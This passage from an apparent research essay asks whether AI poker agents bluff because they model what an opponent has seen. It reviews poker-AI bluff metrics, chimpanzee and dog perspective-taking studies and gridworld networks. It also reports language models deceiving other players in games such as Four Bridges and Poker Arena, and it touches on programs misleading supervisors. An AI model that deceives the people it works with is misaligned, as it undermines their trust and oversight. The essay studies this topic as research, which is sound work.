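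Calculating the opponent's beliefs took too much computing, so Začiragić and colleagues approximated them from the log. They compared each hand with the average strength of the hands players had held when making the same move in similar circumstances. That average is the same whether or not the opponent has seen the card. If the agent raised with a seven that the opponent had already seen, both detectors would therefore label the raise a bluff. Under the original definition, this would not be a bluff, because the opponent would know how weak the hand was.

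The regret-minimising agent attempted more bluffs than the DQN agent, but their success rates were similar. The rates were 36% and 34% respectively by the simple detector, and 37% and 39% by the other. A bluff counted as successful if the opponent folded immediately, so the success rate depends largely on how willing the opponent is to fold. The comparison also used only one pair of trained agents, and the regret-minimising agent had not trained enough to reach an equilibrium.

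Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, tried to capture intention as well. Seven language models played 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em and gave written reasons for their actions. A bluff was any bet or raise after the first shared cards with a less than 35% chance of winning. The bluffing score has four parts:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of bluffs after which everyone else folded | 0.40 |
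| Share of bluffs that a language-model judge rated as intentional | 0.25 |
| Share of bluffs made when the shared cards favoured bluffing | 0.20 |
| Half the rate of calling with weak hands, divided by the rate of bluffing | 0.15 |

The judge reads the player's reasoning and decides whether the player knew its own hand was weak. This separates deliberate bluffs from mistakes, such as betting because of a misread hand, but it only tests what the player knows about its own cards. A model that follows the rule "with a Queen, bet half the time" and writes "I have a Queen, so this is a bluff" would get full marks for intention without considering what the opponent has seen.

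The last part of the score also rises as the model bluffs less, up to a cap. If a model sensibly stopped bluffing opponents who had seen its cards, this part could rise while the others rose or fell, which would make the total hard to interpret.

The samples are also small. The highest score, 0.83 for the model Grok 4, comes from six bluffs, of which four succeeded. If one more had failed, the score would have been 0.76. Singla and colleagues treat anything under 20 bluffs as low confidence. They name GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and GPT-5.4 was one of the players, although they write that the judge comes from a model family with no player at the table.

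A third scoring method comes closer to the question. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude play poker together, in some sessions with a file for notes. They separated simple bluffs from bluffs that the agent made because it predicted that this opponent would fold. The second kind occurred in 18.2% of hands when agents had notes and some advice on poker, in 11.6% when they had only notes, and never when they had no notes. The predictions were about habits, such as one player's tendency to fold to aggressive bets late in a hand. An agent could exploit such a habit on every hand without noticing that the opponent had just seen its cards.

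In ordinary play, none of these scores could separate the two agents the test is meant to distinguish. A belief-tracking agent and an agent with a two-line rule both bet half of their Queens, both succeed whenever the opponent folds, and could both encode that a Queen is weak. The simple Leduc detector could still help count bets within each condition. About 62% of the cards in a full deck are below a ten, so 385 weak hands would take roughly 630 deals per condition. But neither Leduc agent has an input that reports a look, so the experimenter would first have to add looks to the game and retrain both agents, several times each.

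## What experiments of this design have found

Nobody appears to have published this test on a poker or Stratego agent. A short search of preprints about bluffing programs found a few related poker studies, but none changed what the opponent had seen. The search did not cover Stratego separately, so it may have missed relevant work. In the closest experiments, a chimpanzee or a neural network competes for food with a rival that has seen some events and missed others.

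In most of these experiments, the subject makes a competitive choice that doesn't require misleading anyone: it tries to pick food that its rival will leave alone. Every trial therefore has a right answer, which makes the results easier to score than a bluff rate that should often be one half. Bluffing is harder because the agent must also work out what the opponent will conclude from the bet itself.

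### Poker studies that changed something else

*Suspicion-Agent* (2023) describes a poker program built on the language model GPT-4. Before acting, the program writes down how its opponent tends to play, what the opponent probably thinks of the program's play, and which card the opponent may hold. It then compares possible plans. In one example, it prefers to raise, partly because a raise would make the opponent believe the program has a higher card.

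The study compared versions of the agent instructed to reason about the opponent to different depths, and recorded how often each version chose each action. It did not vary what the opponent knew. If deeper reasoning leads to more raises, that would show that the instructions affect how the agent plays, but not whether it would stop bluffing an opponent who had seen its card.

In an experiment with three copies of Claude, Lin and Hou compared players' behavior before and after the hand in which they first wrote a description of an opponent's style in their notes. Across 43 such cases, the average shift on a combined measure of raising and folding was 0.51. It was 0.27 for players without notes, whose records Lin and Hou split at an arbitrary hand. This comparison concerns a change in what the player knew about its opponent, rather than in what the opponent knew about the player. The descriptions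 were also unreliable. Of 56 that Lin and Hou checked, about 55% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Začiragić and colleagues assume, without testing it, that AI agents bluff "as a byproduct of optimal play" and not as psychological manipulation. This may well be true of their two Leduc agents.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

When two chimpanzees compete for food, the higher-ranking (dominant) one takes nearly everything it can see and reach, so the lower-ranking (subordinate) one does best by going for food the dominant doesn't know about. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) based an experiment on this in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*. They put a subordinate and a dominant in rooms on opposite sides of a third room containing two pieces of food. In some trials, one piece was behind a small barrier where only the subordinate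 could see it.

Subordinate chimpanzees went much more often for food that only they could see than for food that the dominant could see too. They got a small head start, and on some trials the dominant's door was shut, so they could not wait to see where the dominant was going. Another group failed to reproduce the result in 2002. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, attribute the failure to that group's small testing area, and report that a 2007 experiment with the original spacing reproduced the result.

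Those experiments concern what a rival can see now. A poker opponent who has looked at a card and put it back is in a different position, because what matters is what it saw earlier. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, studied this case. An experimenter hid a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth barriers, where the dominant could not see it at the moment of choice. What the dominant had seen beforehand varied:

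- Uninformed: the dominant's door stayed shut while the experimenter hid the fruit.
- Misinformed: the dominant watched the experimenter hide the fruit, but its door was shut when the experimenter moved the fruit behind the other barrier.
- Informed: the dominant watched everything. There were two versions of this condition, one with a move and one without, to match the other two conditions.

The subordinate always saw the whole procedure, including whether the dominant's door was open. The fruit and the barriers were the same, and only what the dominant had seen differed, so this is an opponent-information change in the sense used for the card game.

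Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairings with different dominants. Each pair had four trials in each of the four conditions, for 528 trials in all. Subordinates got significantly more fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching informed condition. In both comparisons, eight of the nine animals did better against the less informed dominant, and the ninth showed no difference.

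But these figures partly reflect the dominant's behavior. A dominant that doesn't know where the fruit is will get less of it even if the subordinate acts as before. How often the subordinate went for the barriers is a better measure, because it had to set off before the dominant's door opened. Subordinates held back significantly more often when the dominant was informed than when it was uninformed. In the comparison with misinformed dominants, six of seven animals differed in the expected direction, but the result was not statistically significant (P = 0.109). The evidence that chimpanzees respond to a rival's ignorance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they respond to its being misinformed.

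The subordinates' success did not change significantly over the four sessions, so they probably did not learn the right response during the experiment. By contrast, Hare and colleagues mention a 1990 study in which chimpanzees learned to ask for food from a person who had seen where it was hidden, rather than from one who hadn't. Those chimpanzees needed scores of trials with feedback after each one, so they may only have learned which cue led to food.

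In another experiment, Hare and colleagues let a dominant watch the hiding, then replaced it with one that had not watched. Subordinates adjusted to the switch, which suggests that they kept track of which animal had seen what. The same control would be easy to add to the card game. If a new opponent replaces one that has looked, the agent should return to its ordinary bluff rate.

The subordinates did less well when the experimenter hid two pieces of fruit and the dominant saw only one being hidden. They did not consistently choose the other piece. Hare and colleagues attributed this to a change in the competition rather than a lack of social understanding. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

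### Ignorance and false belief

A subordinate could pass some of these tests by following the rule "never take food that a dominant has looked at". Kaminski and colleagues call this the evil eye hypothesis, and it resembles the poker rule "never bluff after a look". The misinformed condition counts against the simplest version, because the dominant had seen that piece of fruit before the experimenter moved it. But a subordinate could still follow the narrower rule "never take food that a dominant has looked at in its present location".

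To test the narrower rule, Kaminski and colleagues had two chimpanzees take turns choosing from three cups, two of which contained food. One chimpanzee, the subject, saw the experimenter fill both, while its competitor saw only one being filled. Neither could see the other's first choice.

If the competitor chooses first, it will probably take the piece of food it knows about, so the subject should pick the other one. If the subject chooses first, it can take either piece. The evil eye rule predicts that in both cases the subject will avoid the piece its competitor saw.

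The ten chimpanzees did not follow that rule. Excluding trials on which they picked the empty cup, their individual rates of choosing the food the competitor had not seen average 59% when they chose second and 50% when they chose first. The difference is statistically significant but small. Twelve six-year-old children, playing for toys, averaged 76% when they chose second and 40% when they chose first. Kaminski and colleagues suggest that the task was hard for the chimpanzees because they had to remember what was in each cup and resist reaching for food they knew was there.

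Neither this experiment nor the barrier experiment shows that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. In the barrier experiment, the subordinate should go for the fruit whether the dominant is uninformed or misinformed, and Kaminski and colleagues note that subordinates treated the two cases alike. The Open University's teaching material on the experiment draws the same conclusion. The card game distinguishes an uninformed opponent from a misinformed one because the correct bluff rate is different for each.

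Kaminski and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which ignorance and false belief call for different choices. Both animals saw the experimenter put a good reward under one of three cups. The experimenter then either lifted the reward and put it back or moved it to another cup, with or without the competitor watching. The competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight. The subject could then try for the good reward or take a smaller, safe one from a separate table.

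| Last event | Competitor saw it? | Cup the competitor should choose | Best choice for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward lifted and put back | yes | the right one | safe reward |
| Reward moved | yes | the right one | safe reward |
| Reward lifted and put back | no | the right one | safe reward |
| Reward moved | no | the wrong one | good reward |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. The competitor missed the last event in both, but it has a false belief only in the bottom row. The third row serves the same purpose as the poker control in which the dealer secretly swaps one Queen for another.

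The eight chimpanzees tried for the good reward more often when the competitor had missed the last event (P = 0.006), but it made no difference whether the reward had moved. Six-year-olds, however, tried for the good reward more often when it had moved (P = 0.027). Three-year-olds mostly took the safe reward, regardless of what the competitor had seen.

With six trials each, the chimpanzees completed only 48 trials per condition. By the formula used for the card game, detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 takes about 55 trials per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, although comparing each animal with itself helps somewhat. Kaminski and colleagues leave open why the chimpanzees failed. The animals may have no concept of false belief, or they may have one but be unable to resist going for food when they know where it is. Or understanding false beliefs may depend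 on years of using language.

Results can also depend on what is measured. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) cites later experiments that recorded where apes looked instead of what they chose. In those, apes did seem to anticipate that somebody with a false belief would search in the wrong place. Similarly, an agent might fail to adjust its bluffing even though another measurement would show that it registers the opponent's false belief.

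### Networks tested on what they practised

A neural network can learn to respond to what a rival sees if its training rewards it for doing so. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) built a simple version of the chimpanzee task on a grid with a subordinate, a dominant and one piece of food. The network controls the subordinate, which gains 1,000 points for eating the food if it is outside the dominant's field of view, loses 1,000 if it is inside, and loses 0.1 points at every step. To choose correctly, the network has to combine the dominant's position and facing direction with the food's position.

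Labash and colleagues trained four versions of the subordinate agent for 20 million steps each. The versions differed in whether they saw the grid as a fixed map or from the subordinate's own viewpoint, and in whether they moved by compass direction or forward, back, left and right. The best version used its own viewpoint for both vision and movement. It took unwatched food in 93.38% of trials and avoided watched food in 99.3%. The worst took only 32.59% of the food that was safe to eat.

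The dominant agent in this experiment does not move or learn. A fixed rule about its field of view determines the reward, so the network never has to predict what the dominant will do. The rewards would be the same if the dominant were a statue and any food in front of it were poisonous. Labash and colleagues set out to show that the network's behavior depends on the dominant's line of sight, and it does, but the network could do this without representing the dominant as an agent that sees.

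In three of the four versions, linear probes trained on each layer's activity could predict whether the dominant could see the food. The probes were most accurate around the last convolutional layer and the memory layer. The training rewards depend on whether the dominant can see the food, so a successful network would very likely encode this somewhere.

Identifying what a rival sees is different from acting on it. Labash and colleagues trained some networks only to classify whether the dominant could see the food. Those given a fixed map passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while those given the subordinate's viewpoint reached about 83% after 20 rounds. In the full task, however, the networks with a map did worse because they had trouble turning the information into moves. A poker network that fails to change its bluffing could have the same trouble.

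The evaluation covered every permitted starting position, but these came from the same range as the training positions, so it didn't test the agents in any new kind of situation. In psychology, level 1 perspective taking is the ability to work out what another person sees, and level 2 is the ability to also work out how it looks to that person. Labash and colleagues claim only "level 0" for their agents, meaning level 1 behavior that appears only after extensive training. Children and chimpanzees solve level 1 tasks without being trained on them.

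A much more varied set of tasks gives a similar result. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) places a large and a small treat in two of five boxes and then sometimes moves them. An opponent watches from the other side, but a wall blocks its view of some of these events. The opponent then heads for the best treat it knows about, and gets there first if both players want the same box. The player should therefore take the large treat if the opponent will go elsewhere, and otherwise the small one.

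The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations. Varying the positions and the order of events produces 47,040 different trials. Michelson and colleagues showed a network the sequence of events and trained it to name the right box. They gave it the correct answer for each training trial, so it did not have to discover the answer by playing. When training covered the full range of opponent beliefs, the network was right at least 97% of the time.

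### Networks tested on new opponent beliefs

The high scores in *Standoff* depended on that coverage. Michelson and colleagues also trained networks on every trial without an opponent, plus trials in which the opponent had only one of the nine combinations of beliefs, such as knowing where both treats were. These networks did well when the new situation called for the same size of treat as the familiar one, but badly otherwise, particularly with uninformed or misinformed opponents.

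A network would behave this way if it had learned "take the small treat if there is an opponent, and the large one if there isn't". That rule always gives the right choice in training and needs no information about what the opponent saw. It fails when the opponent has missed something, just as "never bluff after a look" fails when the opponent is misinformed.

When Michelson and colleagues trained networks on a single combination with no opponent present, most also did badly on other sequences with no opponent, even though the answer was always the large treat. Those networks had trouble following treats through unfamiliar moves, which has nothing to do with beliefs. This problem does not explain the failure of the networks that had practised every trial without an opponent.

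However, a network trained only against fully informed opponents cannot learn what an uninformed one will do. In *Standoff*, an opponent that has seen neither treat goes to the nearest box, but the training trials never show this. In some of the hardest trials, the opponent knew nothing about the large treat and was wrong about the small one, and it sometimes went to the box with the large treat by chance.

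A follow-up, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025), deals with some of these problems by splitting the player into modules. One set computes what the player has seen, where it thinks the treats are and which box to choose, and a matching set does the same for the opponent. With hand-written rules in every module, the player is right on every trial. The researchers could then replace one module at a time with a small neural network to see which part was hard to learn.

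Each version was trained on three increasingly varied sets of trials. The first had no opponent, the second added fully informed opponents, and the third added simple cases of ignorance, which let the network learn how an opponent behaves when it has missed something. The final test included misinformed opponents, which were absent from all three training sets.

The module for the opponent's vision did worst. It outputs only whether a wall is blocking the opponent's view at each of five moments. When this was the only learned part of the player, and the training set left out the complex beliefs, the player chose the right box in 40–52% of the complex trials, compared with 20% expected from guessing. By contrast, the modules for recognizing which treats the opponent could see and for forming the opponent's beliefs carried over to complex trials once training had included simple ignorance.

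One likely reason is that the modules learned only from whether the final choice of box was right. If every opponent in training is fully informed, a vision module that always reports a clear view will never cause a mistake. A poker network that learns only from chips won and lost could likewise fail to track what its opponent has seen if that never affects its results in training.

Michelson and colleagues also tried to improve the results by having the player use the same network for itself and its opponent. This follows simulation theory, the psychological theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position. A module that has learned to infer a treat's location from what the player saw might do the same with what the opponent saw.

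Sharing did not help the modules for seeing treats or forming beliefs, and it helped only slightly with the choice of box. One difficulty is that the player never misses an event. Michelson and colleagues therefore hid up to half of the events from the player at random during training. This clearly helped the shared module for seeing treats, but did not consistently help the others.

These findings bear on Ataraxos, which uses the same move network for both sides in its simulated games. Ataraxos cannot see its opponent's pieces, so unlike the player in the treat game, it has plenty of practice with hidden information. It may therefore benefit more from sharing, but using one network for both players does not guarantee that it will handle a false belief correctly. Michelson and colleagues also based the figures for the modules on the three of twenty training runs that performed best on familiar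 trials.

The most encouraging result on unfamiliar beliefs comes from a network that watches other agents but does not play. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it to predict where agents would go in a maze. Each agent had a favorite object but had to visit a star before collecting it. The agent could see only the five-by-five area around it and had to remember the rest. When it reached the star, the objects had a 10% chance of swapping places.

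They then set up a version of the Sally-Anne test, a standard test of false belief in which someone leaves an object somewhere and it is moved while they are away. The agent saw its favorite object and walked to the star, and the objects swapped places. If the star was close enough for the agent to see the swap, the agent became much less likely to turn back. If the star was farther away, the agent turned back as if the swap had not happened.

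The observing network predicted both patterns, even for agents that were not in its training set, although its own view of the maze showed where the object had gone. It made the same distinction less sharply in ordinary mazes, and sometimes predicted that a swap would affect an agent too far away to see it. When the training population included agents with different fields of view, the network could infer from an agent's past behavior how far it could see.

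The predictions followed the same pattern even when Rabinowitz and colleagues removed all swaps from the network's training, so that it had never seen an agent act on a false belief. The network had, however, watched many agents return to objects that were out of sight, and could have learned that agents go back to where they last saw an object. That rule is enough to pass the test, and it is close to what a belief-tracking agent needs because it depends on what the other agent has seen, not on where things really are. But the network only had to make predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave it to future work to put such a network inside an agent that must choose its own actions.

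### Language models

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) varied what players knew about each other in a game played by four language models at a time. Three rooms contain food, and players lose a point in a fourth, the "death room". One player knows which room is bad. The others normally don't know that anyone has this information, but in the "Aware" condition the experimenters tell everybody that one player does. In that condition, deception, which here includes keeping silent, fell sharply in six of the eight models tested, for example from 90% to 0% of games for GPT-5.6 Sol. It stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The informed player also heard the announcement, and the others seem to have pressed that player more often to identify itself, so deception may have fallen in response to direct questions rather than to what the others knew.

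Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separated inferring an opponent's belief from using it. GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs whose beliefs about its next move the researchers could read exactly. It chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when it worked from its own estimate of that belief, and in 52 of the 54 when the researchers gave it the true belief. In a separate test, its estimates were less accurate than always answering "one half". Editing DeepStack's range supplies the belief in the same way.

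### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

The results for animals and networks are easier to compare when they are arranged by how much practice the subject had with the condition in the test:

| Subject | Practice with the tested condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labash and colleagues' best agent | Extensive | Took 93.38% of unwatched food, avoided 99.3% of watched food |
| *Standoff* network, all opponent beliefs in training | Extensive | At least 97% correct |
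| *Standoff* network, one combination of opponent beliefs in training | None with the other combinations | Good only where the familiar size of treat was right |
| Player with a learned opponent-vision module | None with complex beliefs | 40–52% correct |
| Observing network | None with swaps, in one version | Predicted the effect of false beliefs |
| Chimpanzees, ignorant competitor | None in the experiment | Adjusted their choices |
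| Chimpanzees, competitor with a false belief | None in the experiment | No adjustment beyond that for ignorance |

The chimpanzees scored lower than the trained networks, but their scores are better evidence of a general ability because nobody had trained the animals on the task. However, as Labash and colleagues point out, the chimpanzees had dealt with many other chimpanzees before the experiment. They may have learned from experience that a rival who missed something is less of a threat. The networks had no such history, so the fairest comparison is with a network that has played varied opponents but has not encountered the particular belief in the test.

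For the same reason, some of the networks' failures are more informative than others. The *Standoff* networks that had met only informed opponents had no evidence about how any other kind would act. The players in the follow-up had seen uninformed opponents, so their difficulty with misinformed ones is more informative. The proposed training for the poker network is closer to the follow-up's, with looks followed by an exchange appearing only in the test.

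On this evidence, a poker network trained with looks should have little trouble learning to check a Queen that the opponent has seen. Learning to play against a misinformed opponent is likely to be much harder.

The chimpanzees treated a competitor with a false belief like one that was merely ignorant, and a poker agent might fail in the same way. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda cite a 2025 modelling study which found that agents with limited resources do better to track what others know than what they believe. Such a poker agent would store whether its opponent knows its card, but not which card the opponent saw. After any secret exchange it would treat the opponent as uninformed and go back to bluffing half the time. It would then bluff too rarely when the opponent had seen an Ace, and too often when the dealer had replaced one Queen with another.

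## Interpreting a shift or its absence

Suppose an agent bets half of its Queens when its opponent has not looked at the card and none when the opponent has. Its bluffing clearly responds to whether the opponent looked, but the agent might have worked out what the opponent believes or only reacted to the look. Psychologists have argued about the same ambiguity in chimpanzees since the 1990s, and most of their arguments apply to programs too.

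### Reacting to a look without attributing a belief

An agent that tracks its opponent's beliefs has to infer them from something it can observe, such as the opponent turning to face the card. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling...*, argue that the usual experiments on animals cannot distinguish a subject that infers a belief from a cue and acts on the belief from one with a rule that leads straight from the cue to the action, because both behave the same way. In the card game, the rule might be "if the opponent faced my card, do not bluff".

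*Snipping or Editing?* presents the philosopher Elliott Sober's account of two explanations for how a subordinate chimpanzee behaves when it competes with a dominant one for food. If the subordinate reads minds, it forms beliefs about the dominant's behavior, uses them to form beliefs about the dominant's mind, and acts on those. If it only reads behavior, it acts directly on its beliefs about the dominant's behavior. The second explanation looks preferable when both predict the same choices, because it assumes less.

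The objection applies even to sophisticated behavior. Western scrub-jays hide food, and tend to move it later if a competitor was watching. They also keep track of which bird watched which hiding place. *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) points out that a jay could do this by remembering that a certain bird's head had pointed at a certain spot, without thinking that the other bird *knows* about the food.

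Adding conditions can rule out a particular rule. The misinformed opponent faced the agent's card, but the right move is still to bluff, so an agent that bluffs there is not following the rule "the opponent faced my card, so do not bluff". It might instead be following a longer rule, such as "go by the card the opponent last faced, unless the opponent has watched an exchange since", which gives the right bluff rate in all four conditions. A critic can write a similar rule for any experiment by listing whatever the subject could have used to infer the belief. Critics therefore speak of a "logical problem" that further experiments of the same kind cannot solve.

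### Conditions with only the belief in common

Penn and Povinelli proposed a more systematic version of the food competition, which Michelson and colleagues built into their *Standoff* gridworld. Subjects must learn to find food alone and then to give way to a dominant competitor before they take the test, which has at least eight sequences of events. A simple rule might fit several of these sequences, but is unlikely to fit all of them.

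The payoffs also have to make simple rules score poorly. Michelson and colleagues note that with five boxes, for example, the large treat must be worth more than five times as much as the small one, or a player could do well by always taking the small treat. The card game already has a similar safeguard. A bluff loses 1 chip against an opponent who has seen the Queen and wins 1 against a misinformed one. If these hands are equally common, an agent that treats them alike averages zero chips from its Queens, however often it bluffs.

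Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, defends mindreading experiments on animals using two of John Stuart Mill's methods. In the method of difference, the experimenter changes only what a competitor can see. This is never quite possible, because the competitor's view cannot change unless something observable, such as the position of its head, changes too. The method of agreement deals with this problem by producing the same mental state in many different ways. Chimpanzees treat a competitor as unable to see food if it faces away, if its eyes are closed, or if an opaque barrier is in the way. These situations look different, but in all of them the competitor cannot see the food.

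Halina adds that this is the kind of evidence needed to meet the critics' own definition. Penn and Povinelli accept that an animal reads minds, in a minimal sense, if it groups outwardly different situations by the mental state behind them. Their remaining objection is the *theoretician's dilemma*, which applies to every science. If a theoretical term links observable causes to observable effects, one could always state the links directly and drop the term. By that reasoning, physicists would have no evidence for electrons, since they could make the same predictions from a long enough list of which instrument readings follow which others.

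The method of agreement is easy to use in the card game, because an opponent can learn the agent's card without facing it. The dealer could name the card aloud or show it in a mirror. The dealer could also use a pack of one Ace and one Queen, give the agent one card, and show the opponent the other. An opponent who sees the Ace then knows that the agent holds the Queen, so the agent should stop bluffing. When every card is an independent draw, as in the control with a spare card, the opponent learns nothing about the agent's card from seeing an Ace, so the bluff rate should not change. An agent that responds correctly in both cases is not responding to where the opponent was facing.

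### The goggles experiment

Another reply to the objection is to make sure the subject has never had a chance to learn the rule. In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to do this, which Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later refined. An animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that differ only in the color of the rim, and finds that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and can beg for food from either. The animal has never watched anyone else use the goggles, so it has to apply its own experience to someone else to tell which person can see.

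In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) ran a version with boxes. Eighteen chimpanzees could steal a piece of banana from either of two boxes while a human competitor sat on the other side. If she saw a hand in a box, she pulled the food away. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of fly screen. While the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see a peanut through the screen but not through the opaque lid. When the lids were closed, both looked opaque to the chimpanzee, but the competitor could still see through the screen. She kept her body centered and looked down between the boxes to avoid giving cues.

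The chimpanzees chose the opaque box in about 56% of trials, compared with about 48% when the competitor had left the room and one of the lids was plainly transparent, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.01). Their choices did not improve over the 24 trials, which suggests they had not learned from losing food under the screen. The effect was small, though. In training, where they could see which box the competitor was facing, the same animals had to choose correctly at least 83% of the time to qualify.

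Karg and colleagues acknowledge an explanation that doesn't involve mental states. The chimpanzees might have learned that one can see through the screen, and then avoided food with an unobstructed line to the competitor's eyes. They also cite the psychologist Gergely Csibra, who holds that a subject has a mental concept of seeing only if it understands that seeing leads the viewer to represent something about the world.

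A later study of apes partly meets this demand. According to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024), the apes watched a video in which a person hid behind a barrier while somebody else moved an object. One group had learned first-hand that the barrier was opaque, and the other that it was see-through from close up. The first group was more likely to look towards where the person would mistakenly search. These apes seem to have used their own experience to predict an action based on a false belief.

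For a poker agent, the dealer could put the agent's card in a colored sleeve. Blue sleeves are see-through from the opponent's side, and red ones are not. The test needs one network trained in both seats. During training, it sees sleeves only in the opponent's seat, where it plays against a programmed bettor and learns that it can read a card through a blue sleeve. In the agent's seat, it trains with the opponent getting ordinary looks at its card, but without sleeves. It is then tested in the agent's seat with a sleeved Queen. If it applies what it learned in the opponent's seat, it should never bluff when the sleeve is blue and should bluff at its usual rate when the sleeve is red.

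Half of the training runs should use the opposite colors, so that an arbitrary reaction to blue averages out. A network could easily fail this test. Using the same modules for a player and its opponent mostly did not help the networks in *Standoff* infer what the opponent had seen.

### How far a set of rules can go

A large enough set of rules can't be distinguished from a model of beliefs over any fixed list of conditions, because someone can write a rule to bet for each condition where a belief-tracking agent would bet. Telling them apart requires looking at what happens as the list grows.

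Suppose an opponent can learn the agent's card in ten ways, and six of the agent's decisions depend on whether the opponent knows it. An agent that connects every event directly to every decision needs 60 connections. It needs only 16 if the events feed into a single internal variable, "the opponent knows my card", and the decisions depend on that variable. The psychologist Andrew Whiten calls this an intervening variable, and *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes his proposal as the closest thing to a criterion that both camps could accept. Sober's shorter chain is simpler for one event and one decision, but an intervening variable is simpler when there are many of each.

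This suggests testing whether what the agent learns for one decision carries over to another. An Ace is worth 1.5 chips on average if the opponent has not seen it and 1 chip if it has. So if the dealer privately offers the agent 1.25 chips to give up an Ace, the agent should refuse in the first case and accept in the second. An experimenter could train an agent on both selling Aces and bluffing with Queens using ordinary looks, then introduce looks at the leftover card from the two-card pack, but only on hands where the agent has an Ace to sell. The test is whether the agent stops bluffing the first time its opponent sees a leftover Ace. An agent with an intervening variable could do so, while an agent with separate rules would have learned no rule for this case. A pass is more informative than a failure, because training might have linked the leftover card directly to selling even in an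 agent that has such a variable.

Experimenters also know much more about a program's past than about a chimpanzee's. A critic can suggest that a chimpanzee learned the right rule in the wild, but experimenters can check a network's training log for every combination of events it has met. If an exchange never followed a look in training, the network cannot have learned a rule specific to that sequence from the rewards. It may still have learned separate rules for looks and for exchanges that happen to combine correctly.

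If an agent's rules are general enough, the disagreement over whether it follows rules or models its opponent's beliefs is mostly about words. Rules that gave the right answer for every new way of informing or misleading an opponent would have to account for everything that affects the opponent's belief and combine it correctly. It is hard to see what a model of beliefs would add. Such rules would matter just as much as a belief model to a developer who wants to know whether a program could mislead its supervisors. Narrow rules that fail as soon as the cue changes would matter less.

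### When the bluff rate does not move

A flat bluff rate is at least as hard to interpret. Lonardo and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in advance in their study of dogs. Each dog saw that one of two tunnels contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. Before the test, the experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping noises with a knife and board. A dog that remembered the screens would go to the transparent one to watch her, and 23 of the 32 dogs in the test went there first. Lonardo and colleagues excluded another five dogs that never looked through it in two attempts.

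The experimenter then looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket. The dogs were no more likely to follow her gaze when she could see the bucket than when the opaque screen blocked her view. In a separate task, they did not prefer to steal food from the place she could not see. Most of the dogs had shown that they remembered which screen was which, so forgetting is a poor explanation for these results.

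A card-playing agent needs a similar check, because it may never have received the information about what its opponent saw. The experimenter can compare saved inputs, ask a language model who saw which card, or look for another decision that depends on the same information. If the agent sells its Ace for 1.25 chips only when the opponent has seen it, the agent has evidently registered what the opponent saw, and an unchanged bluff rate needs some other explanation.

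*The input may also be unfamiliar.* A network trained without exchanges will respond to one more or less arbitrarily, and the responses of different training runs can cancel out when averaged. If five runs give bluff rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7 against a misinformed opponent, the average is 0.5, even though the exchange affected every network. The experimenter should therefore look at each run separately and, if the rates vary far more than they do on ordinary hands, retrain the networks with exchanges in other contexts.

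In some conditions, the equilibrium of the enlarged game predicts no change in bluffing. With a pot-sized bet, this happens when the probability of a secret look is below one half. If the same network also plays the opponent's seat, its calling rate can show whether it took the looks into account. At a 30% chance of a look, an opponent who has not looked should call 29% of bets instead of 50%. A network that makes this adjustment has taken the looks into account, even if it bluffs as before. Otherwise, the experimenter can raise the chance of a look above the threshold or let both players know about the look.

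*A small sample* can hide a real effect, especially one as small as the chimpanzees' preference for the opaque box. By the formula used for the card game, an experiment needs about 600 trials per condition to detect a difference between 48% and 56% four times out of five. Karg and colleagues had 432, though comparing each animal with itself helps somewhat. The same experiment on another group of chimpanzees could well have found no preference. Anyone who reports a flat bluff rate should therefore state how large a shift the data rule out.

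If the experimenter has dealt with all of these, they can reasonably conclude that the agent does not track beliefs, at least when it decides whether to bluff. Another experiment by Karg and colleagues shows why it would be risky to conclude more. They gave 25 chimpanzees experience with a mask that was either opaque or see-through. An experimenter then held up a mask that looked the same and turned towards a toy. The chimpanzees looked towards the toy in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. Taken alone, this would suggest that chimpanzees cannot apply their own experience to others, but all except one of the animals in the box experiment had also taken part in this one. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze may be too quick and automatic to reveal what the animal understands.

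An agent could likewise keep accurate track of what its opponents know without showing it in its bluffs. If every opponent in training called at the same rate whether or not it had looked, the agent would have learned that their knowledge makes no difference to what they do, so it would have no reason to bluff differently.

### Bluffs that count as deception

An agent that fails the test could still count as deceptive, because some definitions of deception do not require the deceiver to represent beliefs.

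In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action as good as the one it chose. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were certain to come anyway. He would still start it if the car were certain to burn anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect.

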